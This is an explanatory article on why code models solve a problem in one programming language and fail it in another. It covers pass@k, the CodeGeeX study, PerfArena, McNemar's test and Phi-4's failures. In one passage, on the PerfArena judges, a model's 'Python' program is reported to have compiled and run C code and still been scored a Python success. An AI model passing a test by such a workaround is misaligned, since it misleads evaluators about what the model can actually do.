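# Why a code model can solve a problem in one programming language and fail it in another

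## Pass rates and why the programming language should not matter

A code model is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that writes programs. A user describes a task in ordinary words and names a programming language, and the model returns a program in that language. Researchers test such models by giving them a fixed set of problems and running the programs they return. The share of programs that work is the model's pass rate. Many researchers now pose the same problems in several programming languages, and a model's pass rate often changes with the language. The difference between its pass rates in two languages is the language gap.

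Pass rates can differ widely between languages. *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny et al., 2026) tested 24 publicly available models on the same contest problems in twelve languages. Averaged over the models, the pass rate was 48% in Python, about 44% in Java and C++, and below 29% in Scala. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) found that smaller models do especially badly in Rust, a strict language with comparatively little public code. The strongest commercial models solve nearly all well-known practice problems, which leaves little room for a gap. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha et al., 2026) tested 13 models in seven languages on 99 problems from LeetCode, a practice site for programmers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99.7% of them.

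Any gap between languages seems odd, because a problem of this sort asks for an algorithm, a step-by-step method that does not depend on the language. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) describes the code that a human contestant submits as a translation of a plan, and the plan as the real work. A model that has the plan should be able to translate it into Go as well as into Python. Yet *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia et al., 2023) reported that its model could solve a problem in one language and fail it in another, and suggested two possible causes.

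### How a test poses a problem

Most tests use one of two formats. The older is the function format, and its best-known example is HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues released with OpenAI's early code model Codex in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Each problem gives the model a signature, which is the line with a function's name and inputs, and a short description with an example or two. The model writes the rest of the function. A checking program then runs the function on a list of inputs, 7.7 per problem on average, and compares the answers with the right ones. Researchers call these hidden tests because the model does not see the list.

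HumanEval covers only Python. To test other languages, Zheng and colleagues rewrote all 164 problems by hand in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go, making 820 problem-language pairs including the Python originals. The collection is published as THUDM's *humaneval-x*, where each entry holds the prompt, a reference solution and the tests for one language.

In the input/output format, which programming contests use, the model writes a complete program that reads and prints text. Each test pairs an input with its expected output, such as "25 15" and "5". Ivanova and colleagues converted all their problems to this format so that one set of tests would work for twelve languages. In the function format, someone has to rewrite the test code for each language, and a one-line check in Python can take several lines in Java.

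The researchers try to change only what the language requires. Rua and colleagues send every model the same prompt for a given problem, changing only the part about the language. Ivanova and colleagues begin by telling the model that it is an expert programmer in the language they are testing, such as Python or Go.

Each program then receives a verdict. "Accepted" means it gave the right answer on every test. Otherwise, the verdict is the type of failure: a wrong answer, a crash, too much time, too much memory, or a compile error, meaning the computer could not turn the source code into a runnable program. Ivanova and colleagues allow six seconds and 4 GB of memory per test in every language.

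A program fails if it fails any one test, but a program that passes them all may still have errors the tests don't catch. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added 80 times as many tests to HumanEval and corrected some faulty reference solutions. Almost every pass rate fell, and pass@1, the score that most of these studies report, fell by as much as 19.3%.

### How pass@1 works

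Pass@1 is the share of problems for which the model's first program passes every test. If the first attempt succeeds on 76 problems out of 100, pass@1 is 76%.

A complication is that a model usually chooses its output partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a working program on one occasion and a broken one on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore drew 200 programs for each problem and counted the ones that passed. From those counts they estimated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. With n programs drawn, of which c pass, the estimate for one problem is

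pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked blindly from the n, are all failures. The score for the whole test is the average over its problems. At k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, and pass@1 becomes a plain average of successes, the form in which *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation in several languages, gives it.

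Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems for which Codex's chance of passing with a single program was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A chance of 0.17 corresponds to 34 successes in 200, for which the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.85, so the model would probably fail with one program but pass at least once in ten. The expected pass@1 over the three problems is 0.36, but a tester who draws one program per problem can only measure 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Rua and colleagues draw one program for each problem and language, while Ivanova and colleagues average ten runs.

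### One problem in Python and in Go

One of the problems that Zheng and colleagues rewrote asks for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Euclid's method, more than two thousand years old, solves it: replace the pair (a, b) by b and the remainder of a divided by b, and repeat until the second number is zero. In Python:

```python
def greatest_common_divisor(a: int, b: int) -> int:
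    while b != 0:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

In Go, a language that Google created:

```go
func GreatestCommonDivisor(a int, b int) int {
    for b != 0 {
        a, b = b, a%b
    }
    return a
}
```

For 25 and 15, both programs go through the pairs (25, 15), (15, 10), (10, 5) and (5, 0) and return 5. The line that computes each new pair is the same in both, apart from two spaces.

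Even so, a program with the right method can fail in one language for reasons that do not exist in the other. Go is statically typed, which means the compiler checks the type of every value (whole number, text and so on) before the program runs, and a mismatch prevents it from compiling. In Python, the word "int" in the first line is only a note to the reader, and a mismatch shows up only when the program reaches the line that causes it, if at all. Go also forbids unused variables. If each function set up a counter and never used it, the Python version would still pass every test, but the Go version would not compile.

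The line the two functions share also behaves slightly differently in each language. Given −3 and 6, the Python function returns 3 and the Go function returns −3, because the two languages give the remainder of a negative number different signs. Tests with only positive inputs would not reveal this difference.

### Finding the method and writing it down

Hadhoud and colleagues separate two abilities that an ordinary pass rate lumps together. One is problem solving, by which they mean deriving a correct and efficient algorithm. The other is implementation, turning that algorithm into correct and efficient code. For a given programming language, the split looks like this:

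P(pass in a language) = P(finding a correct method) × P(writing it correctly, within the limits, in that language)

Suppose a model finds a correct method for 80 out of 100 problems, whichever language it uses. In Python it implements the method correctly 95% of the time, so its pass rate is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. In a rarer language it does so only 60% of the time, so its pass rate is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The language gap is 28 percentage points, all of it due to errors in writing the code.

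Real models fail at both steps. Hadhoud and colleagues gave 19 models 83 contest problems, first with the problem statement alone and then with an expert's written explanation of the solution. The explanation raised the average pass@1 from 23.2% to 37.7%, so the models had often missed the method. Even with the explanation, they failed most of the problems on average, and GPT-5, the best of the 19, failed about 17%. These results show that writing the program is itself difficult, but they cover only C++, so they don't show how much the difficulty differs between languages.

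The worked example also assumes that the 0.8 is the same in both languages. This holds if a model chooses a method first and only then writes it in Python or Go, in which case a language gap reflects trouble with grammar, libraries or speed. But a model produces its output piece by piece, and the request for Go is part of its input at every step. The language could therefore influence which method the model uses, or whether it finds a correct one at all.

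A second model might write the rarer language as reliably as Python, 95% of the time, but find a correct method for only about half of the problems when the request names that language. Its pass rate there is 0.505 × 0.95, which is again 0.48. Pass rates cannot distinguish this model, which often fails to find a solution, from the first, which only makes slips in an unfamiliar language. Whether finding a method depends on the language is in dispute.

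### What a model learns from

The answer depends partly on how models learn. In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and code. In the procedure Zheng and colleagues describe for their own model, the model takes in a stretch of code and predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training procedure then compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Nothing in this procedure separates the method for solving a problem from the language it is written in. Euclid's method looks different as text in Python and in Go, and a model may or may not learn to treat the two versions as the same idea.

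Post-training is later training on chosen examples or on rewards, such as a reward for each program that passes its tests. It shapes how the model answers and reasons, and it can change pass rates considerably. When Chen and colleagues trained Codex further on correct stand-alone functions, its pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, scientists who assessed the field for an international report think improvement increasingly comes from this stage. Ivanova and colleagues suspect that Python dominates the training of current models, especially their reasoning training.

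A model's training cut-off is the date after which nothing was added to its training data. For Claude Opus 5 it is May 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A test problem that was public before the cut-off may be in the training data, along with solutions to it. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand for this reason. They knew of more than ten public code collections with solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site.

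Ivanova and colleagues rely on dates instead, and base their main comparison on problems released from February to May 2025. That protection does not last, because problems that were new to the models in their study were released a year or more before the cut-off of Claude Opus 5.

### Candidate explanations

Researchers have several candidate explanations for a language gap, and more than one can be true of the same gap.

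- Features of the languages may make a problem easier in one than in another, through built-in tools, strict rules such as static typing, or the speed at which programs run.
- The training data may contain a near-duplicate, a program that is the same as the solution or almost the same, in one language and none in the other.
- The model may have had more training in one language, or a different kind, for instance post-training exercises that were nearly all in Python.
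- The test may not be the same in every language, as when a translated check still expects an answer in the form that Python would print.
- Chance may decide, since a model that solves a problem only some of the time can pass in one language and fail in the other with no difference in skill.

Strict rules and slow execution mostly lower the chance that a model writes its method down correctly, and have little effect on whether it finds one. Thin training in a language could make either step less likely to succeed. A near-duplicate contains the method, so it helps with both steps, but only in the language where the copy exists. A faulty test or an unlucky draw can produce a gap even in a model that does each step equally well in both languages.

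## The 2023 CodeGeeX study and its two conjectures

Researchers at Tsinghua University, Zhipu.AI and Huawei trained CodeGeeX, a code model with 13 billion parameters, between April and June 2022. The training data contained 158 billion tokens of code in 23 languages, and the model went through it more than five times. The team started each segment of training code with a comment naming the language, such as "# language: Python", and started the test prompts the same way.

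Zheng and colleagues released CodeGeeX in September 2022 and published a full paper in 2023. Until then, researchers had mostly tested multilingual models only in Python. Tests in other languages usually compared the text of a model's program with a reference solution, which is a poor guide to whether the program works. With HumanEval-X, the team could run programs in five languages on the same 164 problems. They tested CodeGeeX and five other public models, generating 200 programs per problem in each language.

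### Five languages, five pass rates

The table sets CodeGeeX's results beside each language's share of its training code. The remaining 17% or so was in 18 other languages.

| Language | Share of training code | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 26.7% | 22.89% | 60.92% |
| C++ | 28.5% | 17.06% | 51.00% |
| Java | 16.0% | 20.04% | 58.42% |
| JavaScript | 7.1% | 17.59% | 56.33% |
| Go | 4.7% | 14.43% | 47.14% |

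These scores are low by present standards. Of the 13 models that Rua and colleagues tested in November 2026, 12 solved more than 90% of the LeetCode problems. But the CodeGeeX study already showed a clear gap between languages. Pass@1 differed by 8.5 percentage points between Python and Go, or about 14 of the study's 164 problems.

The amount of training code explains only part of this order. Go had the least code of the five languages and the lowest score. But C++ had the most code and scored below Java, which had little more than half as much, and slightly below JavaScript, which had a quarter as much.

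Zheng and colleagues nevertheless thought that a model's best language depended heavily on its training data. They pointed out that CodeGeeX did best in Python and CodeGen-Multi-16B, a 16-billion-parameter model from Salesforce, did best in Java. The Salesforce model fits the claim poorly because its training data had more C++ than Java, and Java was its best language only when it had many attempts. It scored 60.62% in Java and 55.17% in Python at pass@100, but 14.95% in Java and 19.22% in Python at pass@1.

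Sampling temperature may explain part of that reversal. The team used a low temperature, which makes a model stick to its most likely choices, for pass@1 and a high one for pass@10 and pass@100. Chen and colleagues had found that higher temperatures work better with more attempts, because the programs are more varied and only one has to work.

Python-only models did better in Python than multilingual models of similar size. CodeGen-Mono, a version of the Salesforce model trained further on Python alone, had a pass@1 of 29.28%, against 19.22% for the multilingual version. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model needs more capacity to master several languages. They wrote that a human programmer grasps the general ideas of programming, so learning one language helps with the next. Their model, by contrast, seemed to need capacity to store its knowledge of each language separately.

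### Two conjectures about the same problem in two languages

Zheng and colleagues looked at the problems individually, because an average over 164 problems could differ between languages if every problem were slightly harder in one of them. They found that many problems had quite different pass rates in different languages, at both low and high temperatures and also in three of the other models. Random sampling can't account for large differences, because with 200 programs a true pass rate of 5% will usually be measured as between 2% and 8%.

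Their conclusion offers two possible explanations. Neither is more than a sentence fragment in the paper, and both begin with "could".

The first is that features of a language make some problems easier in it, and their example is problems that are easier in Python. One of the HumanEval-X problems shows what they may have had in mind. It asks for a function that sorts the values at every third position of a list and leaves the rest alone. Python has a notation for "every third element", so one line does the work:

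```python
def sort_third(l: list):
    l[::3] = sorted(l[::3])
    return l
```

Go has no such notation, so the function has to collect the values, sort them and put them back:

```go
func SortThird(l []int) []int {
    var thirds []int
    for i := 0; i < len(l); i += 3 {
        thirds = append(thirds, l[i])
    }
    sort.Ints(thirds)
    for i, v := range thirds {
        l[3*i] = v
    }
    return l
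}
```

The Go program must also import the library that contains the sorting function. A model that knows the method has more chances to make a mistake in Go.

The other conjecture is that the training data contained a similar program in one language but not in another. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid this, but many of them ask for common operations, such as finding a greatest common divisor, that programmers have written many times. Chen and colleagues also released the problems with Python solutions on GitHub in 2021, before CodeGeeX's training began. Zheng and colleagues wrote the versions in the other four languages themselves, so if copies of the test reached the training data, they were probably in Python.

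In either case, Zheng and colleagues wrote, the model had "a long way to go" before it could reason reliably. They had made the same argument more strongly in their September 2022 release post, saying that the model had "mastered" the grammar of these languages but still could not solve the same problem in all of them. The 2023 paper says that such failures happen "on occasion". The conference version of August 2023 reports the same scores, but its conclusion omits both conjectures and the judgment that the model had "a long way to go".

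The verdict that the model did not work the problem out fits the near-copy conjecture better than the one about language features. Under the near-copy conjecture, the model succeeds in Python because it has seen the answer and fails in Go because it hasn't. If Go merely requires more lines and stricter bookkeeping, the model may have reasoned correctly in both languages and made a small mistake in writing the Go code. Human programmers also find some tasks easier in Python.

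Zheng and colleagues tested neither conjecture, though their data allowed a rough check. If language features were responsible, a given problem should be easier in the same languages for every model, whereas if near-copies were responsible, the pattern should depend on each model's training data. The team plotted the pattern for four models but did not compare them problem by problem. That comparison would have been imperfect, because the models were trained on overlapping public code. Later researchers tested both conjectures more directly, using contest problems and searches of training data.

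### Splitting the attempts between languages

If some problems are easier in Java and others in Python, a model with 100 attempts per problem might solve more problems by dividing those attempts among languages. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues extended the standard pass@k formula, in which n is the number of programs generated for a problem and c is the number that pass.

Chen and colleagues rejected a simpler estimate, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed pass rate c/n, because it is biased. Suppose one of 200 programs passes. The formula gives a pass@100 of exactly 0.5, because a random pick of 100 programs out of the 200 includes the passing one half the time. The simpler estimate gives 0.39. Over many repetitions of the experiment, the formula is right on average and the simpler estimate is too low.

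For a split budget, let n₁ attempts go to the first language, n₂ to the second and so on, with the numbers adding up to k. Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the numbers of correct programs among the n drawn in each language. The estimate for one problem becomes

pass@k (split) = 1 − [C(n − c₁, n₁) / C(n, n₁)] × [C(n − c₂, n₂) / C(n, n₂)] × …

Each fraction is the chance that all the attempts in one language fail, so their product is the chance that every attempt in every language fails.

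Suppose a model never solves a certain problem in Python but solves it in 5% of its Java attempts. If it makes 100 attempts in Python, all of them fail. If 20 of the 100 attempts are in Java instead, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, even if every attempt in the other three languages fails.

The split can also lower the chance of solving a problem. Suppose the model solves another problem in 1% of its Python programs and never in any other language. With 100 Python attempts, its chance of success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. With 20, it is about 0.18.

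Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of dividing 100 attempts at each problem among five languages. CodeGeeX solved 60.92% of the problems when all 100 attempts were in Python, its best language, and 62.41% when each language got 20. It solved 62.95% when the split was roughly proportional to the training code (32 for Python, 33 for C++, 20 for Java, 9 for JavaScript and 6 for Go). This was a gain of about two percentage points over Python alone, or three problems out of 164.

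CodeGeeX's score rose when some attempts were moved out of Python, which could not have happened if Python had been its best language for every problem. Some problems were apparently easier for it in another language, so a general advantage for Python cannot be the full explanation. The other models also gained from the proportional split, by 0.7 to 3.0 points. The evidence is weaker for CodeGen-Multi-6B, the smaller of the two Salesforce models, which scored 53.94% with the split and 53.91% in Java alone in the team's main results.

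The gain of three problems is a net figure. The split helped on some problems and hurt on others, so more than three may have depended on the language. Unless the losses were also large, the small gain suggests that few problems were like the Java example above, out of reach in Python but fairly easy in another language.

The practical value is limited too. With a split budget, a problem counts as solved if a program in any language passes, which doesn't help someone who needs the program in Go. The user also needs tests to pick out the working program from the 100. The method makes more sense for contests that accept several languages, and DeepMind had already used it for AlphaCode. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind generated half of the programs in Python and half in C++ to make them more varied.

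### How the programs failed

Zheng and colleagues also ran the programs that four models wrote and sorted them by result. In every language except Go, the most common failure was a wrong answer, and wrong answers made up between 44% and 75% of all programs. Most of these programs were valid code with faulty logic.

Go programs often failed to compile. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to Go's ban on unused variables and imports, which they thought made the compiler reject many programs whose logic was correct. According to *Unused local variables*, a page on the Go tutorial site YourBasic, the ban is deliberate because an unused variable may be a sign of a bug.

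This supports the conjecture about language features, at least for Go, but only indirectly, because Zheng and colleagues did not count how many of the rejected programs had unused variables or imports, or how many would have passed the tests without them. The compile errors are also somewhat at odds with the earlier statement that the model had mastered the grammar of all these languages.

Other models have since had the same trouble. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026) tested how well eight publicly available models, including Mixtral and Llama 3, translate programs between languages. All of them struggled to write Go. The weakest models failed at nearly every translation into Go or Rust and did best in Java and Python. The study also attributes the difficulty with Go to the language's strict rules, again without isolating their effect.

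### Translating in both directions

HumanEval-X can also test translation. The model receives a correct program in one language and the first line of the function in another, and has to write the rest. Zheng and colleagues left out the problem description so that the model could not solve the problem from scratch. They tested CodeGeeX, and a version trained further on translation examples, in all twenty directions between the five languages.

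For the original CodeGeeX, translating a correct program was easier than solving the problem from a description only in some directions, even though the program already contains the method. Its pass@1 was 43.41% when it translated from Java into Python, nearly twice the 22.89% it scored when writing Python from a description. When it translated from Python into Go, it scored 9.56%, less than the 14.43% it scored when writing Go from a description. The two tasks use different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a correct Python program evidently did little to help the model write Go.

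Translation scores for a pair of languages could differ widely by direction. The further-trained version had a pass@100 of 93.57% from Go into Python and 46.37% from Python into Go. Zheng and colleagues reported that scores in the two directions were usually negatively correlated. They took this as a sign that the models lacked a high-level understanding of how the languages relate.

The 2023 CodeGeeX study suggested two causes. One was the uneven training data, with 26.6% of the code in Python and 4.7% in Go. The other was that some languages, such as Go with its ban on unused variables, are harder to write correctly.

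Both causes concern how well a model writes the target language, and that may be enough to produce the pattern without any failure of understanding. If a model read all five languages perfectly but wrote some better than others, its score would depend only on the target language. It would score higher translating into its best language than out of it, so high scores in one direction would go with lower scores in the other. Across the twenty directions between five languages, this alone gives a correlation of −0.25 between a pair's two scores. The published pass@100 scores of the further-trained CodeGeeX give about −0.36, which is not far from that.

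The difficulty of a language also depends partly on the model and its training. In translation from C++ into Go, CodeGen-Multi-16B had a pass@100 of 68.32%, against 52.98% for the further-trained CodeGeeX.

Later studies have also found this asymmetry. *Unraveling the Potential of Large Language Models in Code Translation* (2024) examined 20 models and found them good at translating into Python and much weaker at translating out of it. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 translation systems and found that translating from statically typed languages into dynamically typed ones, such as Python and JavaScript, generally worked better than the reverse. A Python program can leave out the types of its values, so a model translating it into Java has to work them out and write them down.

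Fan and colleagues also classified 570 failed translations of single functions by hand. About 49% had errors that a check could catch before the code ran, most often a function whose name, inputs or types did not match what the task required. Another 27% had faulty logic. Zheng and colleagues found mostly faulty logic, but they studied programs that models wrote from a description. When a model translates a correct program, the method is already in that program, and a larger share of the errors comes from the rules of the new language.

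## Thirteen models in seven languages: how much of the gap is chance

The CodeGeeX team drew 200 programs for each problem and language, while Rua and colleagues drew one for their PerfArena study. They mainly wanted to measure the speed, memory use and energy use of the programs that models write. The speed of a broken program is meaningless, so they first checked whether each program worked. Those checks show which problems each of 13 current models solved in C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and TypeScript.

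### Two problem sets and two judges

The larger set has 99 LeetCode problems, 33 from each of LeetCode's three difficulty levels. Rua and colleagues started from 1,973 public problems and kept those on which users' accepted Python solutions differed most in running time. The prompt gave the model the problem, LeetCode's starter code for the language, and an instruction to think step by step and return a single block of code. For a problem that asks for the number of days between two dates, the Python starter code is an empty method that takes two strings. A script extracted the code from each reply, and LeetCode's judge evaluated it.

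The smaller set has ten programs from the Computer Language Benchmarks Game, a public collection for comparing the speed of languages. They include programs that simulate planets in orbit, draw the Mandelbrot fractal and calculate the digits of pi. Here the model writes the whole program. Rua and colleagues built their own judge, which runs each program on a small input and compares the output with that of a C++ reference program, ignoring differences in spacing and allowing small rounding errors.

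A judge of this kind can reject working programs. The team read the rejected ones and made 21 corrections to the comparison and to the script that extracts the code. In an early round, 15 rejected programs differed from the reference only in formatting, letter case or the order of lines. The judge can also accept programs it should reject. Claude Opus 5.5's Python program for the planet simulation compiled and ran C code, and it still counts as a success in Python.

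LeetCode's judge accepted 8,720 of the 9,009 programs, or 96.8%. Rejection rates ranged from 2.6% in TypeScript to 4.2% in C++, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Of the seven languages, TypeScript is the most used on GitHub and C++ the least. Less popular languages tended to have higher rejection rates, but the correlation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The ten larger programs were harder. Only 80.8% passed, and the models ranged from 31.4% for Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash to 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

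### Mixed verdicts

Each of the 13 models attempted each of the 99 LeetCode problems in all seven languages, giving 1,287 model-problem pairs with seven verdicts each. The judge accepted all seven programs in 1,148 pairs and rejected all seven in six pairs. Those six all involve hard problems and the two models with the lowest pass rates, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Luna. The other 133 pairs have a mixed verdict, meaning the model passed in some languages and failed in others.

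If the 289 rejections fell at random, with every program having the same 3.2% chance of failing, a pair would pass in all seven languages with probability 0.968^7, or about 80%, and nearly all the rest would be mixed. In fact 89.2% of pairs passed everywhere. The failures were in 139 pairs, about half the 263 expected by chance.

Differences between the models explain little of this clustering. If each model fails at random at its own rate, the predicted share of model-problem pairs that pass in every language rises only to about 81%. The failures cluster on particular combinations of model and problem, evidently because some problems are hard for a given model in any language. When a model failed a problem in one language, its chance of failing it in another was at least 27%, compared with an overall failure rate of 3.2%.

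A mixed verdict might still seem to prove that the language matters, because the model has shown that it can solve the problem. But suppose a model passes a hard problem 60% of the time in every language. All seven programs pass with probability 0.6^7 ≈ 0.028, and all seven fail with probability 0.4^7 ≈ 0.002. The probability of a mixed verdict is therefore

1 − 0.6^7 − 0.4^7 ≈ 0.97

even though the language has no effect at all. If the model passes 90% of the time in every language, the probability is still 52%. At 99% it is 7%.

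An invented example shows how much difference chance alone can make. In it, the models always solve 87% of the pairs and never solve 0.5%. On the remaining 12.5%, each program has a 78% chance of passing, whatever the language. The last column of the table gives the result.

| Verdicts in the seven languages | PerfArena, LeetCode problems | Failures scattered at random | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
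| All accepted | 89.2% | 79.6% | 89.2% |
| Mixed | 10.3% | 20.4% | 10.3% |
| All rejected | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

The invented example fits the observed shares to the decimal with no language effect. The shares would also fit if language decided every result in the 133 mixed pairs, with each model always failing the problem in some languages and always solving it in the others. In those pairs, 247 programs failed, or a little under two languages per pair. With one program per cell (one problem in one language), nobody can tell which explanation is right, or what mixture of the two.

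Rua and colleagues name three possible causes of a mixed verdict: a coding mistake specific to the language, a time-out in a slower language, and sampling, which means that a model chooses its output partly at random. At least 11 of the 13 models used sampling. LeetCode's judge may also add some randomness. When the team submitted the same programs five times, the slowest reported running time was typically 1.26 times the fastest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. A program close to the time limit could therefore pass on one submission and fail on the next.

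On the ten larger programs, only 77 of the 130 model-problem pairs (59.2%) had the same verdict in every language. Differences between models matter more here, because the weakest failed most of the time and the strongest never did. If each model had failed at random at its own rate, about half of the pairs would still have had the same verdict in every language. The languages agreed somewhat more often than that, but far less often than on LeetCode. Long programs give a model more places to make a mistake in one language and not in another. They also lower the chance of passing in every language, which produces mixed verdicts by luck.

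### Many programs per cell

Testers can separate a language effect from chance by drawing many programs for each problem in each language and estimating the pass probabilities. Suppose a model's true chance of solving a problem is 90% in Python and 60% in C++. A tester who draws one program in each language will see Python pass and C++ fail 36% of the time. If the chance were 60% in both languages, this would still happen 24% of the time, so seeing it once is weak evidence of a language effect. With ten programs per language, the measured gap has a standard error of about 18 points, which is too large to establish a true gap of 30 points. With 100 programs per language, the standard error falls to about 6 points, which is small enough to show the gap clearly.

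Models do vary this much between runs. *When Elo Lies* (2026) ran models three times on the same eight Codeforces contests and converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale the site uses to rank human contestants. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in its first run, 1503 in the second and 1483 in the third. Kimi K2 varied much less, with all its runs between 1919 and 1948.

Repeating the test reduces only some of the chance variation in a score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the variance into a part from the choice of problems, since another set might have been easier or harder, and a part from the model's random choices. Averaging K programs per problem divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

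*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated that differences between problems accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance in several models' results on a code benchmark, depending on the model. For a model at the upper end, even unlimited runs would remove only 5% of the variance.

A tester can find out whether a particular problem is harder for a model in C++ than in Python only by collecting more programs for that problem, but needs more problems to find out whether a gap would also appear on other problems.

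Repeating runs costs fairly little. The LeetCode programs in PerfArena cost about $105 to generate, so ten per cell would have cost roughly $1,050, although LeetCode limits how fast anyone can submit programs to its judge. Some recent studies repeat their runs. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026), which compares models across nine languages, ran each model ten times on each task. *MindForge* (2026), which compares a model before and after extra training, used three runs on most of its tests. It averaged each task's results over the runs and compared the two versions task by task.

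### McNemar's test

Comparing task by task is also the right way to judge a language gap over a whole set of problems. When each problem has a single yes-or-no result in each language, the standard tool is McNemar's test, which both of those studies use. It sets aside problems with the same result in both languages and checks whether the rest favor one language.

In March 2025, Souza, Gheyi and colleagues tested Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft with 14 billion parameters, on 280 Codeforces problems (*Code Generation with Small Language Models*, 2025). The set had 20 popular problems at each of 14 difficulty ratings from 800 to 2100. Phi-4 wrote three programs per problem in Python and three in C++, and Codeforces judged them all. The prompts differed only in the language they asked for.

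With three attempts per problem (pass@3), Phi-4 solved 63.6% of the problems in Python and 61.1% in C++. It solved 35 problems only in Python and 28 only in C++. The table's other two counts, for problems solved in both languages and in neither, follow from the pass rates.

| | Solved in C++ | Not solved in C++ |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved in Python** | 143 | 35 |
| **Not solved in Python** | 28 | 74 |

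The 143 problems that Phi-4 solved in both languages, and the 74 it solved in neither, give no information about which language suits it better. That leaves 63 problems. If neither language had an advantage overall, each of the 63 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The expected split is 31.5 each way, give or take about 4, and the actual 35 is well within that range. The test turns this into a single number, where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement:

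χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 28)² / 63 = 49 / 63 ≈ 0.78

When there is no real difference, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, and researchers usually use that value as the threshold for significance. Chance alone produces a result of 0.78 or more about 38% of the time, so the gap of 2.5 percentage points is not significant.

The test also does not show that the two languages are equal. With 63 disagreements, only a split of 40 to 23 or wider, a gap of about 6 points, would have been statistically significant. A real gap of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone undetected.

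The same arithmetic gives a partial answer for PerfArena. LeetCode's judge rejected 54 of the 1,287 C++ programs and 33 or 34 of the TypeScript ones. Six pairs failed in all seven languages, and therefore in both of these. Depending on how many of the other failures overlap, χ² is between 5 and 21. Even the lower figure would be significant if the two languages had been chosen in advance.

But seven languages make 21 possible pairs, and C++ and TypeScript have the widest gap. With that many chances to find a gap, a cautious threshold is about 9. The 13 models also attempted the same 99 problems, so a single C++ difficulty in one problem could have made several models fail. When Rua and colleagues compare the speed of the models' programs, they allow for this by resampling whole problems, and the same method would suit the pass rates. The overall gap between C++ and TypeScript may well be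 real, but it is under two points.

### Large effects that cancel out

McNemar's test only detects an overall advantage for one language. Phi-4 could have been much better in Python on some problems and much better in C++ on others, and the test would find nothing if these differences balanced out. The study's figures help to check this, because it also combined the attempts in the two languages, much as Zheng and colleagues did with CodeGeeX.

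Take one problem, and let p be Phi-4's chance of passing with one Python program and q its chance with one C++ program. Two Python programs both fail with probability (1 − p)², two C++ programs with (1 − q)², and one of each with (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the first two expressions exceeds the third by

(p − q)² / 2

which is zero only if the two chances are equal. If the language made no difference on any problem, one attempt in each language would on average do exactly as well as two attempts in one language.

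Phi-4 solved 58.8% of the problems with two Python programs and 57.3% with two C++ programs. The combined pass@1, read as one program in each language, was 63.6%, or 5.5 points above the average of those two figures. The mean of (p − q)² is therefore about 0.11, and its square root is 0.33, so Phi-4's chance of solving the same problem typically differed by roughly 33 points between the languages. This is a rough estimate, since luck on 280 problems could move the 5.5 points by a couple of points either way. Still, it suggests that the language often mattered for individual problems but made almost no difference to the overall score.

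### Why Phi-4's programs failed

Souza and colleagues looked for reasons in the 28 problems that Phi-4 solved only in C++. Of these, 25 had ratings above 1500, and most involved harder topics such as dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller subproblems. The Python programs gave wrong answers on 18 of the 28, exceeded the time limit on 12 and crashed on 9, and some failed in more than one way. Python programs usually run more slowly than C++ programs, so a sound method can time out in Python and pass in C++. Speed does not explain the wrong answers, though, and the study does not similarly break down the 35 problems that Phi-4 solved only in Python.

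One of the researchers, an experienced contest programmer, also read the failed programs for 21 problems that Phi-4 had not solved.

| What the reviewer found | Problems |
|---|---|
| Nearly correct, with small or moderate repairs needed | 8 |
| Correct method, but too slow | 3 |
| Right direction, but far from a solution | 4 |
| Fundamentally wrong | 5 |
| Faulty problem statement | 1 |

In the last case, the script that copied the problem from the website had dropped the exponents from some numbers. The researchers then asked Phi-4 to rewrite the three slow programs in C++ with the same logic. Two passed, and the third failed because it needed a faster algorithm.

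In 11 of the 21 problems, Phi-4 had a sound or nearly sound method but failed in writing the program or running it. Hadhoud and colleagues call these implementation failures, and a change of language or a second attempt can plausibly turn them into successes. The nine problems on which the program was far from a solution or fundamentally wrong look more like failures to find a method. However, the sample is small, with only 21 problems and one reviewer.

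### When a test is too weak to find a gap

A study can also find no significant gap because its test had little chance of detecting one. *Assessing Small Language Models for Code Generation* (Hasan, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 open models with 0.4 to 10 billion parameters, released between 2022 and 2024. It compared languages on HumanEvalPack, which extends the HumanEval problems to several languages and adds tasks in which the model repairs faulty code. Each model wrote ten programs per task in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, and the researchers averaged each model's scores over the tasks.

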